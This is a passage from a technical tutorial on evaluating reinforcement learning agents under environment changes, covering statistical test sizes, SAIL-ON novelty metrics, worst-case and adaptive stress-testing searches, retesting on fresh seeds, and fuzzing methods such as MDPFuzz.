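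Safety limits need a different calculation, because the tester has to show that a failure rate is below a threshold. GS and colleagues calculate that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that an agent fails at most 5% of the time. An agent that fails 5% of the time would complete 45 episodes without a failure only about 10% of the time. Each observed failure raises the number of episodes required, and that number grows quickly as the agent's failure rate approaches the limit. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while the agent still has a realistic chance of passing. This requires a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good makes false passes more likely.

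A small sample can easily miss rare disasters. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about 5% of training runs of a standard algorithm, DQN, did very badly on a small navigation task. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of these. The paper shows one such sample, for which several common types of confidence interval missed the true average. About 30 runs were enough for an accurate average. Likewise, if a change makes an agent crash in one episode out of 20, a test of ten episodes will probably miss the harm. The paper recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons. This method resamples the recorded scores with replacement, perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Because it only reuses recorded scores, it can't account for disasters missing from the sample.

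These measurements describe one trained agent. We can measure that agent precisely over ten thousand episodes and still learn little about the algorithm that trained it, because another training run might produce a more or less robust policy. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, found that comparing algorithms required at least 100 training runs per algorithm and environment to get reliable confidence intervals.

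### Measuring harm in Monopoly and VizDoom

In the DARPA-funded study *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) applied the before-and-after design to two games. They had a program generate at least 100 candidate novelties from a T-SAL description of each game. A person then picked promising ones, programmed them into the game, measured their effect on a trained agent, and revised those with too little effect. This took two to four hours per novelty, not counting the time to write the T-SAL description.

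The Monopoly agent, trained by reinforcement learning, played against three identical opponents with a fixed strategy. In 20 tournaments of 10,000 games each, with the ordinary rules, it won an average of 6,943 games per tournament and each opponent won 1,019. The standard deviation of the agent's wins across tournaments was 45.66. If each game were an independent draw with a 69.43% chance of winning, the standard deviation would be about 46, so luck alone accounts for the variation.

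Bercasio and colleagues called a novelty viable if it noticeably raised or lowered the agent's number of wins. A change of 0.66% to 4% counted as low viability, 4% to 9% as medium, and more than 9% as high. The lowest threshold, one standard deviation (45.66 / 6,943 = 0.66%), is lenient because a novelty with no effect would pass it in about a third of single tournaments.

They then ran three tournaments of 10,000 games for each novelty. The table gives the average of the three, with the wins calculated from the percentages.

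| Monopoly novelty | Change in wins | Wins per 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Players lose $500 when passing GO | +4.6% | 7,261 |
| Players must be in jail to receive cash from a trade | −15.7% | 5,854 |
| Players must be in jail to receive property from a trade | −19.5% | 5,591 |
| Players gain $1,000 when passing GO | −20.6% | 5,513 |
| Players gain $25 at the end of each turn | −26.9% | 5,074 |
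| Players move only when the dice match | −27.5% | 5,031 |
| A property returns to the bank after someone pays rent on it | −28.9% | 4,934 |
| The last bidder in an auction cannot collect money | −96.2% | 261 |
| Nobody pays rent unless the owner is in jail | −99.9% | 7 |

The paper calls these percentages an "absolute win rate", but they must be changes relative to the original number of wins, because an agent that wins 69.43% of its games can't lose 99.9 percentage points. The $1,000 bonus therefore lowers the win rate by 14.3 percentage points, not 20.6.

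Most of these effects are much larger than the margin of error. According to the planning formula, about 300 games before the change and 300 after would usually have been enough to detect the loss from the rule on trading cash. Detecting the effect of the $500 penalty, the only novelty of medium viability, would have taken about 3,200.

A cash bonus hurt the agent, and a cash penalty helped it. The study doesn't explain why, but all the players receive the bonus, so it probably keeps weaker players solvent for longer and gives luck more time to overturn the agent's advantage. A penalty would probably do the opposite.

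The paper reports no check that the worst cases were winnable. Players in this version leave jail after one turn, so a rule that lets only jailed owners collect rent almost abolishes rent. Perhaps the opponents won nearly all of these games, and then an agent that copied their strategy could have won about a quarter of them. Or perhaps hardly anyone went bankrupt and most games ended without a winner. The opponents' win counts would have shown which explanation is right, but the paper gives only the agent's results.

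The paper's table of Monopoly novelties lists nine, but its results table covers 12. The other three have no descriptions, so nobody can reproduce them. They changed the agent's wins by +15.0%, −48.8% and −20.9%, which include the largest gain and the third-largest loss in the study.

VizDoom is a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent trained on 100 ordinary games and then won 99.1% of 1,000 games. The researchers ran 1,000 games with each of six novelties and counted any win rate below 90% as high viability. These results are win rates rather than relative changes.

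| VizDoom novelty | Win rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Player loses 1 health point every 7 turns | 52.6% |
| Player loses an ammunition clip every 40 turns | 46.0% |
| Game turns the player 90 degrees every 3 turns | 39.8% |
| Player loses 1 health point after moving | 31.5% |
| Player loses 2 health points after rotating | 0.4% |
| Game turns the player a further 15 degrees left after each rotation | 0.0% |

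The order of the last two is uncertain, because four wins against none in 1,000 games could be chance. Again, nobody tested whether another policy could win. The agent normally rotates 45 degrees at a time. With the extra turn, a left rotation becomes 60 degrees and a right rotation 30, so the player can face any multiple of 30 degrees, which is finer control than before. This suggests that a policy trained with this change could aim well and that the 0% reflects a weakness in the agent. It is harder to guess whether any policy could cope with losing health at every rotation.

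Every described novelty in both games had medium or high viability, but this doesn't mean that most rule changes are damaging. The researchers chose novelties that looked likely to matter and replaced weak ones. When Dannenhauer and colleagues tested 136 generated novelties without this selection, few did much harm.

### SAIL-ON's trials for adaptive agents

Because an adaptive agent's score may recover after a change, SAIL-ON's evaluators recorded performance throughout a series of games. Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022) describe the protocol in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. In each trial, the agent plays a fixed series of games and gets one attempt at each. The series begins with ordinary games, and at a point hidden from the agent, the evaluators introduce a novelty that lasts for the rest of the trial. Before the next trial, they reset the agent to its initial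 state so that nothing it has learned carries over.

A *baseline agent*, which plays the ordinary game well but has no special means of handling novelty, takes part in the same trials. The injection point varies from trial to trial, because if the change always came at game 51, an agent could begin exploring then. In an Angry Birds demonstration, Pinto and colleagues used 18 novelties with 50 trials each. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary games followed by 100 changed ones.

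After every game, the agent also reports its estimate of the probability that something has changed. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the first alarm comes after the injection. One Angry Birds agent detected one novelty in every trial, after about four changed games on average. It detected another in only 54% of trials, after about 53 games. Holder and colleagues report that how well an agent coped did not directly depend on detecting the novelty accurately.

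Games within a trial are not independent, because what the agent learns in one affects the next. Fifty trials of 100 changed games therefore give 50 independent observations of adaptation, not 5,000. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot benchmark in which each job starts from the state left by earlier jobs, also recommends calculating the margin of error with the whole run as the unit, or otherwise accounting for the dependence between jobs.

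### NRP and PTI

SAIL-ON summarised how agents coped with two ratios. In the final version described by Holder and colleagues, *novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the adaptive agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it:

NRP = agent after / baseline before

*Performance task improvement* (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

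Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 20% after it, and the adaptive agent wins 50% after it. Then NRP = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, which means the adaptive agent reaches 62.5% of the baseline's original win rate. PTI = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 0.71, which means it accounts for 71% of the two agents' combined win rate after the change. A PTI of 0.5 would mean they did equally well.

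The evaluators calculated NRP and PTI over all the changed games (overall) and over the first 10% (initial). They also calculated PTI over the last 10% (final, which they called asymptotic). A hypothetical trial with the same baseline and 100 changed games shows how the periods matter. Agent A drops to a 20% win rate, climbs steadily to 75% over 20 games and stays there. Agent B drops to 50% and never improves.

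| Measure | Games counted | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial NRP | First 10 | 0.42 | 0.625 |
| Overall NRP | All 100 | 0.87 | 0.625 |
| Initial PTI | First 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Overall PTI | All 100 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Final PTI | Last 10 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Agent B is better if the first few games after a change matter most, and agent A is better if the change will last.

NRP depends heavily on the novelty. If a change makes the game so hard that the best possible win rate is 10%, even a perfect agent gets an NRP of only 0.125 against this baseline. To remove this effect, Pinto and colleagues proposed the predecessor of final PTI, which compares both agents on the same changed games.

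But PTI depends just as heavily on the baseline. If the baseline scores zero after the change, PTI = agent after / (agent after + 0) = 1 for any agent that scores above zero. An agent that wins one game in 100 gets the same perfect PTI as one that wins 99. Bercasio and colleagues' agent, for example, won no games with the VizDoom novelty that adds 15 degrees to each rotation. If it were the baseline, any agent that won a single game would get a PTI of 1. If both agents score zero, the ratio is undefined, and Pinto and colleagues set their version to zero in this case.

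In a milder example from the Angry Birds demonstration, an agent scored an apparently strong 0.74 on the forerunner of final PTI under one harmful novelty, though its other results imply that it was earning only about 14% of what the baseline had earned before the change.

Neither ratio includes the agent's own score before the change, so neither measures negative impact. In the worked example, NRP and PTI would be the same whether the agent's win rate had fallen five points from 55% or 45 points from 95%. The ratios also need scores that can't be negative. They would be meaningless in the lava world, where Rainbow averaged −72.5 after the change. It is safer to publish all four averages (each agent before and after the change) and let readers calculate the ratios.

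The definition of NRP also varies between papers. Pinto and colleagues define it as the agent's score after the change divided by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier score. Under this definition, NRP in the worked example is 0.38 instead of 0.625. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), about a Monopoly agent built for SAIL-ON, had already used the simple ratio, so readers can't infer the definition from a paper's publication date.

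### Measuring the drop and the recovery

More recent work measures the agent's fall and recovery directly, without a baseline. Balloch uses four main quantities:

- *Resilience* is the agent's maximum score before the change minus its score afterwards without any adaptation.
- *One-shot adaptive performance* is the score after one episode of experience with the change.
- *Asymptotic adaptive performance* is the level at which the score settles.
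- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps in the changed environment that the agent needs to recover, which in the experiments meant reaching 95% of its maximum there.

Despite its name, resilience is larger for an agent that is harmed more by the change. It is close to negative impact, but it uses the maximum of a noisy score, which tends to exaggerate the drop. In the earlier *NovGrid* paper, Balloch and colleagues used "resilience" to mean how much better the unadapted agent performed than a random agent in the changed environment, so a larger value was better. Goel and colleagues call the immediate drop "novelty impact".

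In a 2022 example from the *NovGrid* paper, an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to open a door with one of two keys. The environment then changed so that the other key opened the door. The agent's score fell to about 0.05, rose to 0.22 after one episode of further learning, and levelled off at about 0.8 after about 300,000 steps. That is more than 1,000 episodes at the average length during training, so a SAIL-ON trial with 100 changed games would have ended long before this agent recovered.

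In a much larger experiment, Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that explore in different ways, on five novelties. After the keys were swapped, plain PPO took about 1.5 million steps to recover. The fastest version, NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the agent's neural network, took 0.97 million. When a simulated walker's thigh became longer, plain PPO needed 3.4 million steps, while NoisyNets and another version, DIAYN, each needed about 1.7 million.

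These averages include only the runs that recovered, which can make an unreliable agent look fast. In one test, lava that had been harmless became deadly. A version called RE3 recovered fastest on average, in 0.90 million steps, but only 20% of its runs recovered. NoisyNets averaged 0.96 million steps, and 80% of its runs recovered. A fairer report would give the share of runs that recovered within a fixed number of steps and the median recovery time across all runs, which for RE3 would be longer than the test.

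Measures that average over the whole period after the change avoid this problem, because a run that never recovers pulls the average down. Gamage and colleagues, for example, use the area under the curve of success rates. Balloch's version averages the final score before the change with the mean score after it. On the deadly lava, RE3 comes seventh of 11 on this measure, and NoisyNets comes first. But including the score from before the change makes this a poor measure of harm, because an agent that falls from 0.90 to an average of 0.60 gets 0.75, the same as one that stays at 0.75 throughout.

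The ranking of agents can also depend on how recovery speed is measured. In a smaller experiment, with three runs per agent, Balloch compared DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of its environment and trains inside it, with WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules. After a key swap, DreamerV2 recovered in 530,000 environment steps and WorldCloner in 980,000. But DreamerV2 made 382 million updates to its policy, against 1.63 million for WorldCloner. An operator would prefer DreamerV2 if the robot can make only a few real attempts, but WorldCloner if computing power is limited.

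Measures of recovery can miss a problem when the score never falls. In another of Balloch's tests, deadly lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal. PPO and WorldCloner found this route and raised their scores from 0.972 to 0.991. DreamerV2 kept taking the old route in every run, even after 2.5 million more steps, so it had nonzero regret despite zero negative impact.

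## Searching for the change that does the most harm

A before-and-after test measures one change at a time, but even a modest set can contain thousands of changes, most of which may do little damage. A tester can use a program to search for the most harmful change, guided by the agent's scores.

### The search problem

Write e₀ for the original environment and E for the set of changed environments that the tester allows. A *maximal-negative-impact search* looks for

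e\* = the e in E that maximises J(π, e₀) − J(π, e)

The first term is the same for every environment e, so the search only has to find the one where the agent's expected score is lowest. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) calls that lowest score the policy's pessimistic value.

The problem has two versions. In the *static* version, the environment keeps the same dynamics for the whole episode, as when a tester lengthens the CartPole pole before the episode starts. In the *dynamic* version, an adversary may pick new dynamics at every step. A CartPole agent might learn to lean into a steady wind, but a dynamic adversary can always blow in the direction the pole is already falling. Since this adversary could also choose the same dynamics at every step, the dynamic worst case is at least as bad as the static one. The two versions test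 different things, so a report has to state which one the tester searched.

If E is small, the tester can try every environment in it, though most sets are far too large for this. Zouitine and colleagues use a grid world where an agent walks to a goal through one of three corridors, losing a point per step. Wind knocks the agent back with probability α in the top corridor, α³ in the middle one and α⁶ in the bottom one. At α = 0.5, these probabilities are 50%, 12.5% and 1.6%. α can take only 25 values between 0 and 0.5, so testing a policy at every value finds the worst one for that policy, apart from error in estimating each score.

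### Choosing the set, the limit and the target

The search can only find what E contains. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained navigation policies on different kinds of generated map. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on sparse maps but collided in 96.7% of episodes on mazes. A policy trained on a combination of map types succeeded in 76.7% of episodes on mazes, so most of the mazes were solvable. A tester who put only sparse maps in E could not have found this weakness, however good the search.

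A limit on the size of the change keeps the search away from the extremes, where every policy fails. With several numerical parameters, one simple way to measure size is to divide each parameter's change by its allowed range and take the largest result. For changes to rules, the tester can count the edits.

Whether a search finds a failure can depend on the exact limit set on the changes it may make. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The network learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement, but this makes no difference to the test. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then searched for small changes to the images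 that would send it more than 10 metres off. When the search could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1, it found no failure. At 0.028 it found one that took 26 steps, and at 0.040 one that took 11.

The limit of 0.027 may not be safe, because the search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. It had two options at each step, and an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second takes 40 one-second steps to cover the 200-metre test, so there are about a trillion sequences.

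The tester also has to say what counts as harm. The lowest scores in the lava world can come from agents that bump into a wall, so a tester worried about safety should maximise V(π, e), the probability of a violation. Regret suits a developer who wants to find failures that a better policy could have avoided, and it is now used as a training objective too. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. They want to prevent agents from competently pursuing the wrong goal, which can happen when a proxy goal and the intended one reward similar behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

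If the target is score, the search also needs a validity check at every round.

### Why search rather than sample?

If an agent fails in one of every 10,000 conditions in E, a tester who draws 1,000 conditions at random has a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, and would need to draw about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even if the sample includes a failure, it will barely change the average.

A search runs its episodes in conditions where the agent already looks weak. Uesato et al. (2019), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, and found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours instead of days. These experiments are old, but the same reasoning applies to any agent whose failures are rare.

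The other reason to search for the most harmful change is that a single confirmed failure refutes the claim that an agent is safe everywhere in the set E, while a thousand successes do not prove it.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may not have been good enough. Only an exhaustive search or a proof can rule out failures. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. A tester can get some idea of a search's strength by planting a flaw, such as a CartPole policy that freezes whenever the pole is between 1.60 and 1.62 metres long, and checking whether the search finds it within the budget.

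Random sampling can put an upper bound on an agent's average failure rate over E. If the agent gets through one episode in each of 3,000 randomly drawn conditions without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.1%. A search gives no such bound, because the conditions it tries are not a random sample. It makes sense to use both methods, and to report the random result as the average and the search result as the worst case found.

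### The steps of a search

Most searches repeat a short loop:

1. *Propose.* Draw a first batch of conditions, spread across E.
2. *Screen.* Throw out any that break the size limit, fail the validity check or repeat an earlier one.
3. *Evaluate.* Run the frozen agent for a few episodes in each remaining condition.
4. *Keep the worst.* Save the conditions where the agent did worst, along with their seeds.
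5. *Mutate.* Make small changes to the saved conditions, such as moving one wall or lengthening the pole by a few centimetres.
6. *Repeat* from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The loop needs only the agent's scores, so it works on an agent whose inner workings the tester can't see. Kohli and colleagues call this approach derivative-free optimisation. In their other approach, a second model learns from experience which situations are likely to cause failure, and the tester concentrates on those. The choice between methods matters most when each episode takes a lot of time or computation to run.

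A common problem is that the search settles on a condition that is worse than all its neighbours but not the worst in E. Zouitine and colleagues note that a policy's value can have many such local minima. For example, a longer pole and weaker pushes might each be harmless alone but disastrous together. A search that changes one parameter at a time would find no drop in performance to lead it to that combination. Adding some new random conditions to every batch, or restarting the search from different places, reduces this risk.

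The other problem is a score too coarse to guide the search. If the tester records only success or failure and the agent succeeds everywhere in the first batch, all the changes score the same and the tester can't pick the worst one to keep. A graded measure helps, such as the largest angle the pole reached or how close a car came to hitting something.

### Mazes that defeated strong navigators

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind. The agents had to find a goal in a 3D maze, which they saw from a first-person view. They trained on new mazes generated by a program, and agents of this type had recently matched human performance on average. The researchers then optimised the structure of the maze to make a trained agent fail.

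Researchers at DeepMind found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal at all. Kohli and colleagues, who worked with them, plotted how often an agent failed on each map. On most maps the probability of failure was low, but on a small fraction it was close to 1. Random sampling almost never produced one of these hard maps, which is why the average had looked so good.

The mazes were also surprisingly simple. When the team removed many of the walls from a maze where the agent often failed, its failure rate stayed high. This step is useful in any search because the remaining walls are better clues to the cause. It also helps keep the test valid, since removing walls leaves a solvable maze solvable and can't make its shortest route longer. Failure in a nearly empty maze is also harder to excuse than failure in a complicated one, where a tired or unlucky human might get lost too.

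Ruderman and colleagues then tried the mazes on other agents, including some with significantly different neural network architectures, and those agents failed too. The weakness therefore probably came from something the agents shared, such as the mazes they had trained on. This means a tester may be able to search with a small, fast agent to find conditions worth trying on a slow one.

If Kang and colleagues' validity check had used another of these navigation agents as the second policy, the tester would have wrongly discarded the mazes behind the study's most important findings as unsolvable. An ordinary path-finding program can determine exactly whether a maze is solvable. Where such a program exists, it is a much better check than a second learned policy.

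More recent work on navigation tries to describe an agent's weaknesses as well as find examples of them. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (October 2026) covers two agents that look for a target in simulated houses, and expresses each weakness as a feature that a program can measure:

| Agent | Feature of the environment | Drop in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Share of positions in the target's room from which the target is visible | 28.5 |
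| DD-PPO | Whether the target is visible from a doorway, in low-visibility rooms | 22.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | Share of the shortest route that passes before the target comes into view | 37.3 |
| Uni-NaVid | Number of moves between rooms on the shortest route | 34.8 |

The drop is the difference in performance between conditions where the feature weakens the agent and contrasting conditions. The two agents had different weaknesses, so we can't assume the transfer that Ruderman and colleagues saw. A feature is also more useful than a single bad maze for repairing an agent. The researchers generated new environments from each agent's top weakness.

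### Searching a generative model of worlds

A maze is easy to mutate, because moving a wall usually gives another maze. A racetrack is harder, because changing a few pixels in a picture of one probably won't give another track. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by searching inside a generative model, a neural network that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data.

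They generated 10,000 tracks with an existing program and trained a variational autoencoder on them. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a picture of a track into ten numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turns ten numbers back into a picture. Every point in the ten-dimensional *latent space* therefore corresponds to something like a track, and nearby points usually give similar ones. The search then worked as follows:

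1. Choose 21 points in the latent space.
2. Decode each into a picture, and replace it with the most similar track from the original program, so that the result is valid.
3. Run the trained agent on each track eight times and average its reward.
4. Shift the next 21 points towards those that gave the lowest rewards.

The researchers did the same for Resource Harvest, a game in which four agents collect resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. Here they searched over the positions of walls and resources and kept the number of resources constant. The longer version of *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares the results with 1,000 random worlds per game, on a reward scale from 0 to 1:

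| Game | Average of random worlds | Worst world found | Best world found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle Racing | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Resource Harvest | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The worst racetrack had many sharp, unexpected corners, and the agent kept crashing. In the worst Resource Harvest world, the resources were too spread out to benefit from growing near each other.

Scattering the resources lowers the reward that any group of agents could collect, so much of the loss in Resource Harvest may be unavoidable, though the paper doesn't estimate the best possible reward. The racing agent's crashes, however, were at least partly avoidable. When the researchers trained new agents on tracks where crashes were common, the crash rate on random tracks fell from 11% to 4%, although the new agents drove more slowly and earned 5% less reward.

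This kind of search can only find environments similar to its training data. The decoder produces tracks like the 10,000 it learned from, and the validity step replaces each with a track from the original program. The agent had trained on similar tracks, so the search found failures that the average had hidden but did not test new rules or physics. To search over those, the tester would first have to add them to the data.

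### Finding the most likely failure

A common objection to worst-case search is that the worst case may never happen. For example, a search might find that a self-driving car crashes when an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment, but no driver could avoid that crash, so the result doesn't help the developer.

*Adaptive stress testing* meets the objection by changing the target. Instead of the most harmful path, it looks for the most likely path that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start with a probability model of the disturbances an agent might meet, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the aim is to

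maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), given that the path ends in a failure

The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the roles reversed. An adversary picks the disturbances, and the system under test is part of its environment. Its reward is

- R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more, if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if the episode ends without one, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the system came to failing
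- log p(x | s) at every other step

The logarithm is there because learning algorithms add up rewards, whereas the probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the path with the highest total is the most probable.

Suppose a drone would crash after either ten moderate gusts, each with a probability of 0.5, or one violent gust with a probability of 0.0001. The first sequence has a log probability of 10 × log 0.5 = −6.9 and the second has −9.2, so the adversary scores higher with the ten moderate gusts. The miss distance, which measures how close the drone came to crashing, guides the adversary's search before it has found a crash.

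The penalty for a miss has to be large. If R_E is zero and the penalty for a near miss is only 2 points, then a calm flight with a log probability of −3 scores −5 in total, which is higher than the score for either crash. The adversary would learn to produce likely near misses. Julian and colleagues avoid this by adding a very large constant to the penalty.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS system. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, using a statistical model built from radar records of the whole US airspace. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

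ACAS X came as a compiled program that hides its internal state, so the researchers couldn't save that state and return to it later. Instead, they had the adversary choose the random seed for each step. The simulator could then return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. Replaying the seeds also reproduces any failure exactly. The adversary chose the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores branches that have earned high rewards, while still trying new ones.

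The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. These rates do not measure the risk on a normal flight, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the search found more near collisions when it had more time.

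In one failure, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb and who should descend, ended up with identical instructions, and gained no vertical separation. This could happen because the messages pass between pairs of aircraft. The developers already knew about the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. In another failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so one began its climb from below the other.

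Other failures were still far-fetched, such as a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerating towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues say this is even rarer than their model predicts, partly because the simulator leaves out pilots' early alerts about nearby traffic. So the failures the method finds are only as realistic as its probability model. If that model is wrong, the method may rank a freak event as the most likely failure and a common one far down the list.

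The most likely path to failure may account for very little of the total risk. If that path has a probability of one in a million, and a million others each have a probability of one in a billion, the others together are 1,000 times as likely. An operator who needs the overall failure rate has to estimate it separately.

The search also does not always find the most likely path. In Julian and colleagues' experiments, with a pixel limit of 0.035 and two options per step (push the aircraft as far as possible left or right), the most likely failure it found had a log-likelihood of −148. They then added the option of doing nothing. The earlier sequence was still available, so the best answer could not have got worse, but the search returned a less likely failure, with a log-likelihood of −216. Running a search several times with different settings and keeping the best result is an easy precaution.

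The same idea works for changes that last a whole episode. If p(e) is the probability of meeting condition e in use, the tester maximises p(e) among the conditions where the agent's score falls below J_min. This makes sense for weather or worn parts. If an opponent might choose the conditions, the worst case is a better target than the most likely failure.

### Retesting the worst case on fresh seeds

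Every search picks the lowest of many noisy scores, and that score is low partly through bad luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 90% in each of 1,000 conditions, and the tester runs 20 episodes per condition. A typical condition will show about 18 successes, but a few of the 1,000 will show far fewer. About 85% of the time, the lowest count will be 12 or 13. The tester would then report that this condition cuts the success rate to 60% or 65%, even though none of the conditions has any effect.

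An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for searching for the most harmful condition, because its formula assumes that the tester chose the condition before seeing the score. For 13 successes out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 43% to 82%, which excludes the true rate of 90%.

The remedy is to run the chosen condition again with new random seeds and report only the new result. Reusing the old seeds would not help, because a frozen agent in a simulator will repeat the same 13 successes. In the example, the agent would succeed in about 180 of 200 new episodes, and the apparent harm would disappear.

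It is better to retest a shortlist than a single condition, since luck also works the other way. A condition with a true success rate of 60% will show 15 or more successes out of 20 about one time in eight, and so may not look like the worst. A reasonable plan for the 1,000 conditions is:

1. Run 20 episodes in each, and keep the 20 conditions with the fewest successes.
2. Run 200 fresh episodes in each of those 20, and pick the worst.
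3. Run another 1,000 fresh episodes in that one, and report this result.

The third step is necessary because the second step also picks the lowest result. If all 20 conditions have a true rate of 90%, the lowest of the 20 new results will be around 86%. The whole plan takes 25,000 episodes, only 5,000 of them for retesting.

Noise can also mislead the search while it is running. A condition that looked harmful by chance becomes a parent for the next round, and the search wastes episodes on its harmless neighbours. Running a few new episodes in each saved condition before mutating it removes many of these false alarms.

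Everett and colleagues ran each world only eight times, and they describe no retest in the longer version of their paper. If the agent's true crash rate on a track is 50%, it has a 1 in 256 chance of crashing in all eight runs, so a search of 1,000 such tracks would find about four that look like certain crashes. The main finding still holds, because their worst track was almost certainly worse than average. At the average crash rate of 11%, eight crashes in a row would happen only about twice in 100 million attempts. But the agent's true reward on that track may well be higher than 0.13.

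How much retesting a failure needs depends on the claim it is supposed to refute. One reproducible near collision is enough to refute the claim that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, however many simulations it took to find. To refute the claim that an agent succeeds at least 85% of the time in every condition, the tester has to estimate a success rate from fresh seeds.

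## Choosing a search method when tests are limited

A search method that chooses tests carefully has less time to run them. In 12 hours on one server, Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 random tests of a MountainCar agent, or 14 per second, but only about 2,400 in the driving simulator CARLA, or one every 18 seconds. Spending two seconds choosing each test would cut the number of MountainCar tests by more than 95%, but the number of CARLA tests by only about 10%.

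### Random sampling and fuzzing

Random sampling needs the least information: only whether the agent passed or failed each test.

A tester who knows what makes a task hard can try the hardest settings first. The method in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* does this, starting with values such as a high initial velocity in CartPole, and then places each new test as far as possible from all earlier ones. If tests already sit at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next goes at 1 and the one after that at 0.5. Spreading the tests out matters because an agent can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. The method needed less than half as much testing as random sampling.

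Fuzzing follows the usual search loop of running the agent, keeping a pool of promising conditions and mutating them. *MDPFuzz* (2021) changes each starting condition slightly, runs the agent again and uses the change in total reward as a measure of the condition's sensitivity. It is most likely to mutate the most sensitive conditions next. A mutated condition that the agent survives joins the pool only if the agent earned less reward than before or passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

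MDPFuzz identifies what is unfamiliar by fitting a statistical model to the states it has already encountered. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program and ran it with and without this model on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each time. The version without the model found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The model more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

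Both versions beat random sampling on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. The Lunar Lander agent failed only about 0.5% of the time, and its failures were clustered, which should have suited a fuzzer.

Other fuzzers focus more on finding different kinds of failure. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, which measures how novel a state is with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on each state the fuzzer encounters. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar states, so CureFuzz favours conditions that lead to large errors, as well as those with low rewards.

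SeqDivFuzz, which *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) describes as an extension of MDPFuzz, stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones. QDFuzz uses the approach of *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which searches for failures across many types of behaviour and maps the results. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce test conditions, then fine-tunes it towards conditions that lead to unfamiliar states.

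### Six methods on three tasks

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared these five fuzzers with random testing. They used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication study. Each method had 12 hours per task on the same hardware, and the researchers repeated every run five times. They chose agents that rarely fail. In 1,000 random tests, the failure rates were 1.1% for MountainCar, 1.6% for BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% for CARLA.

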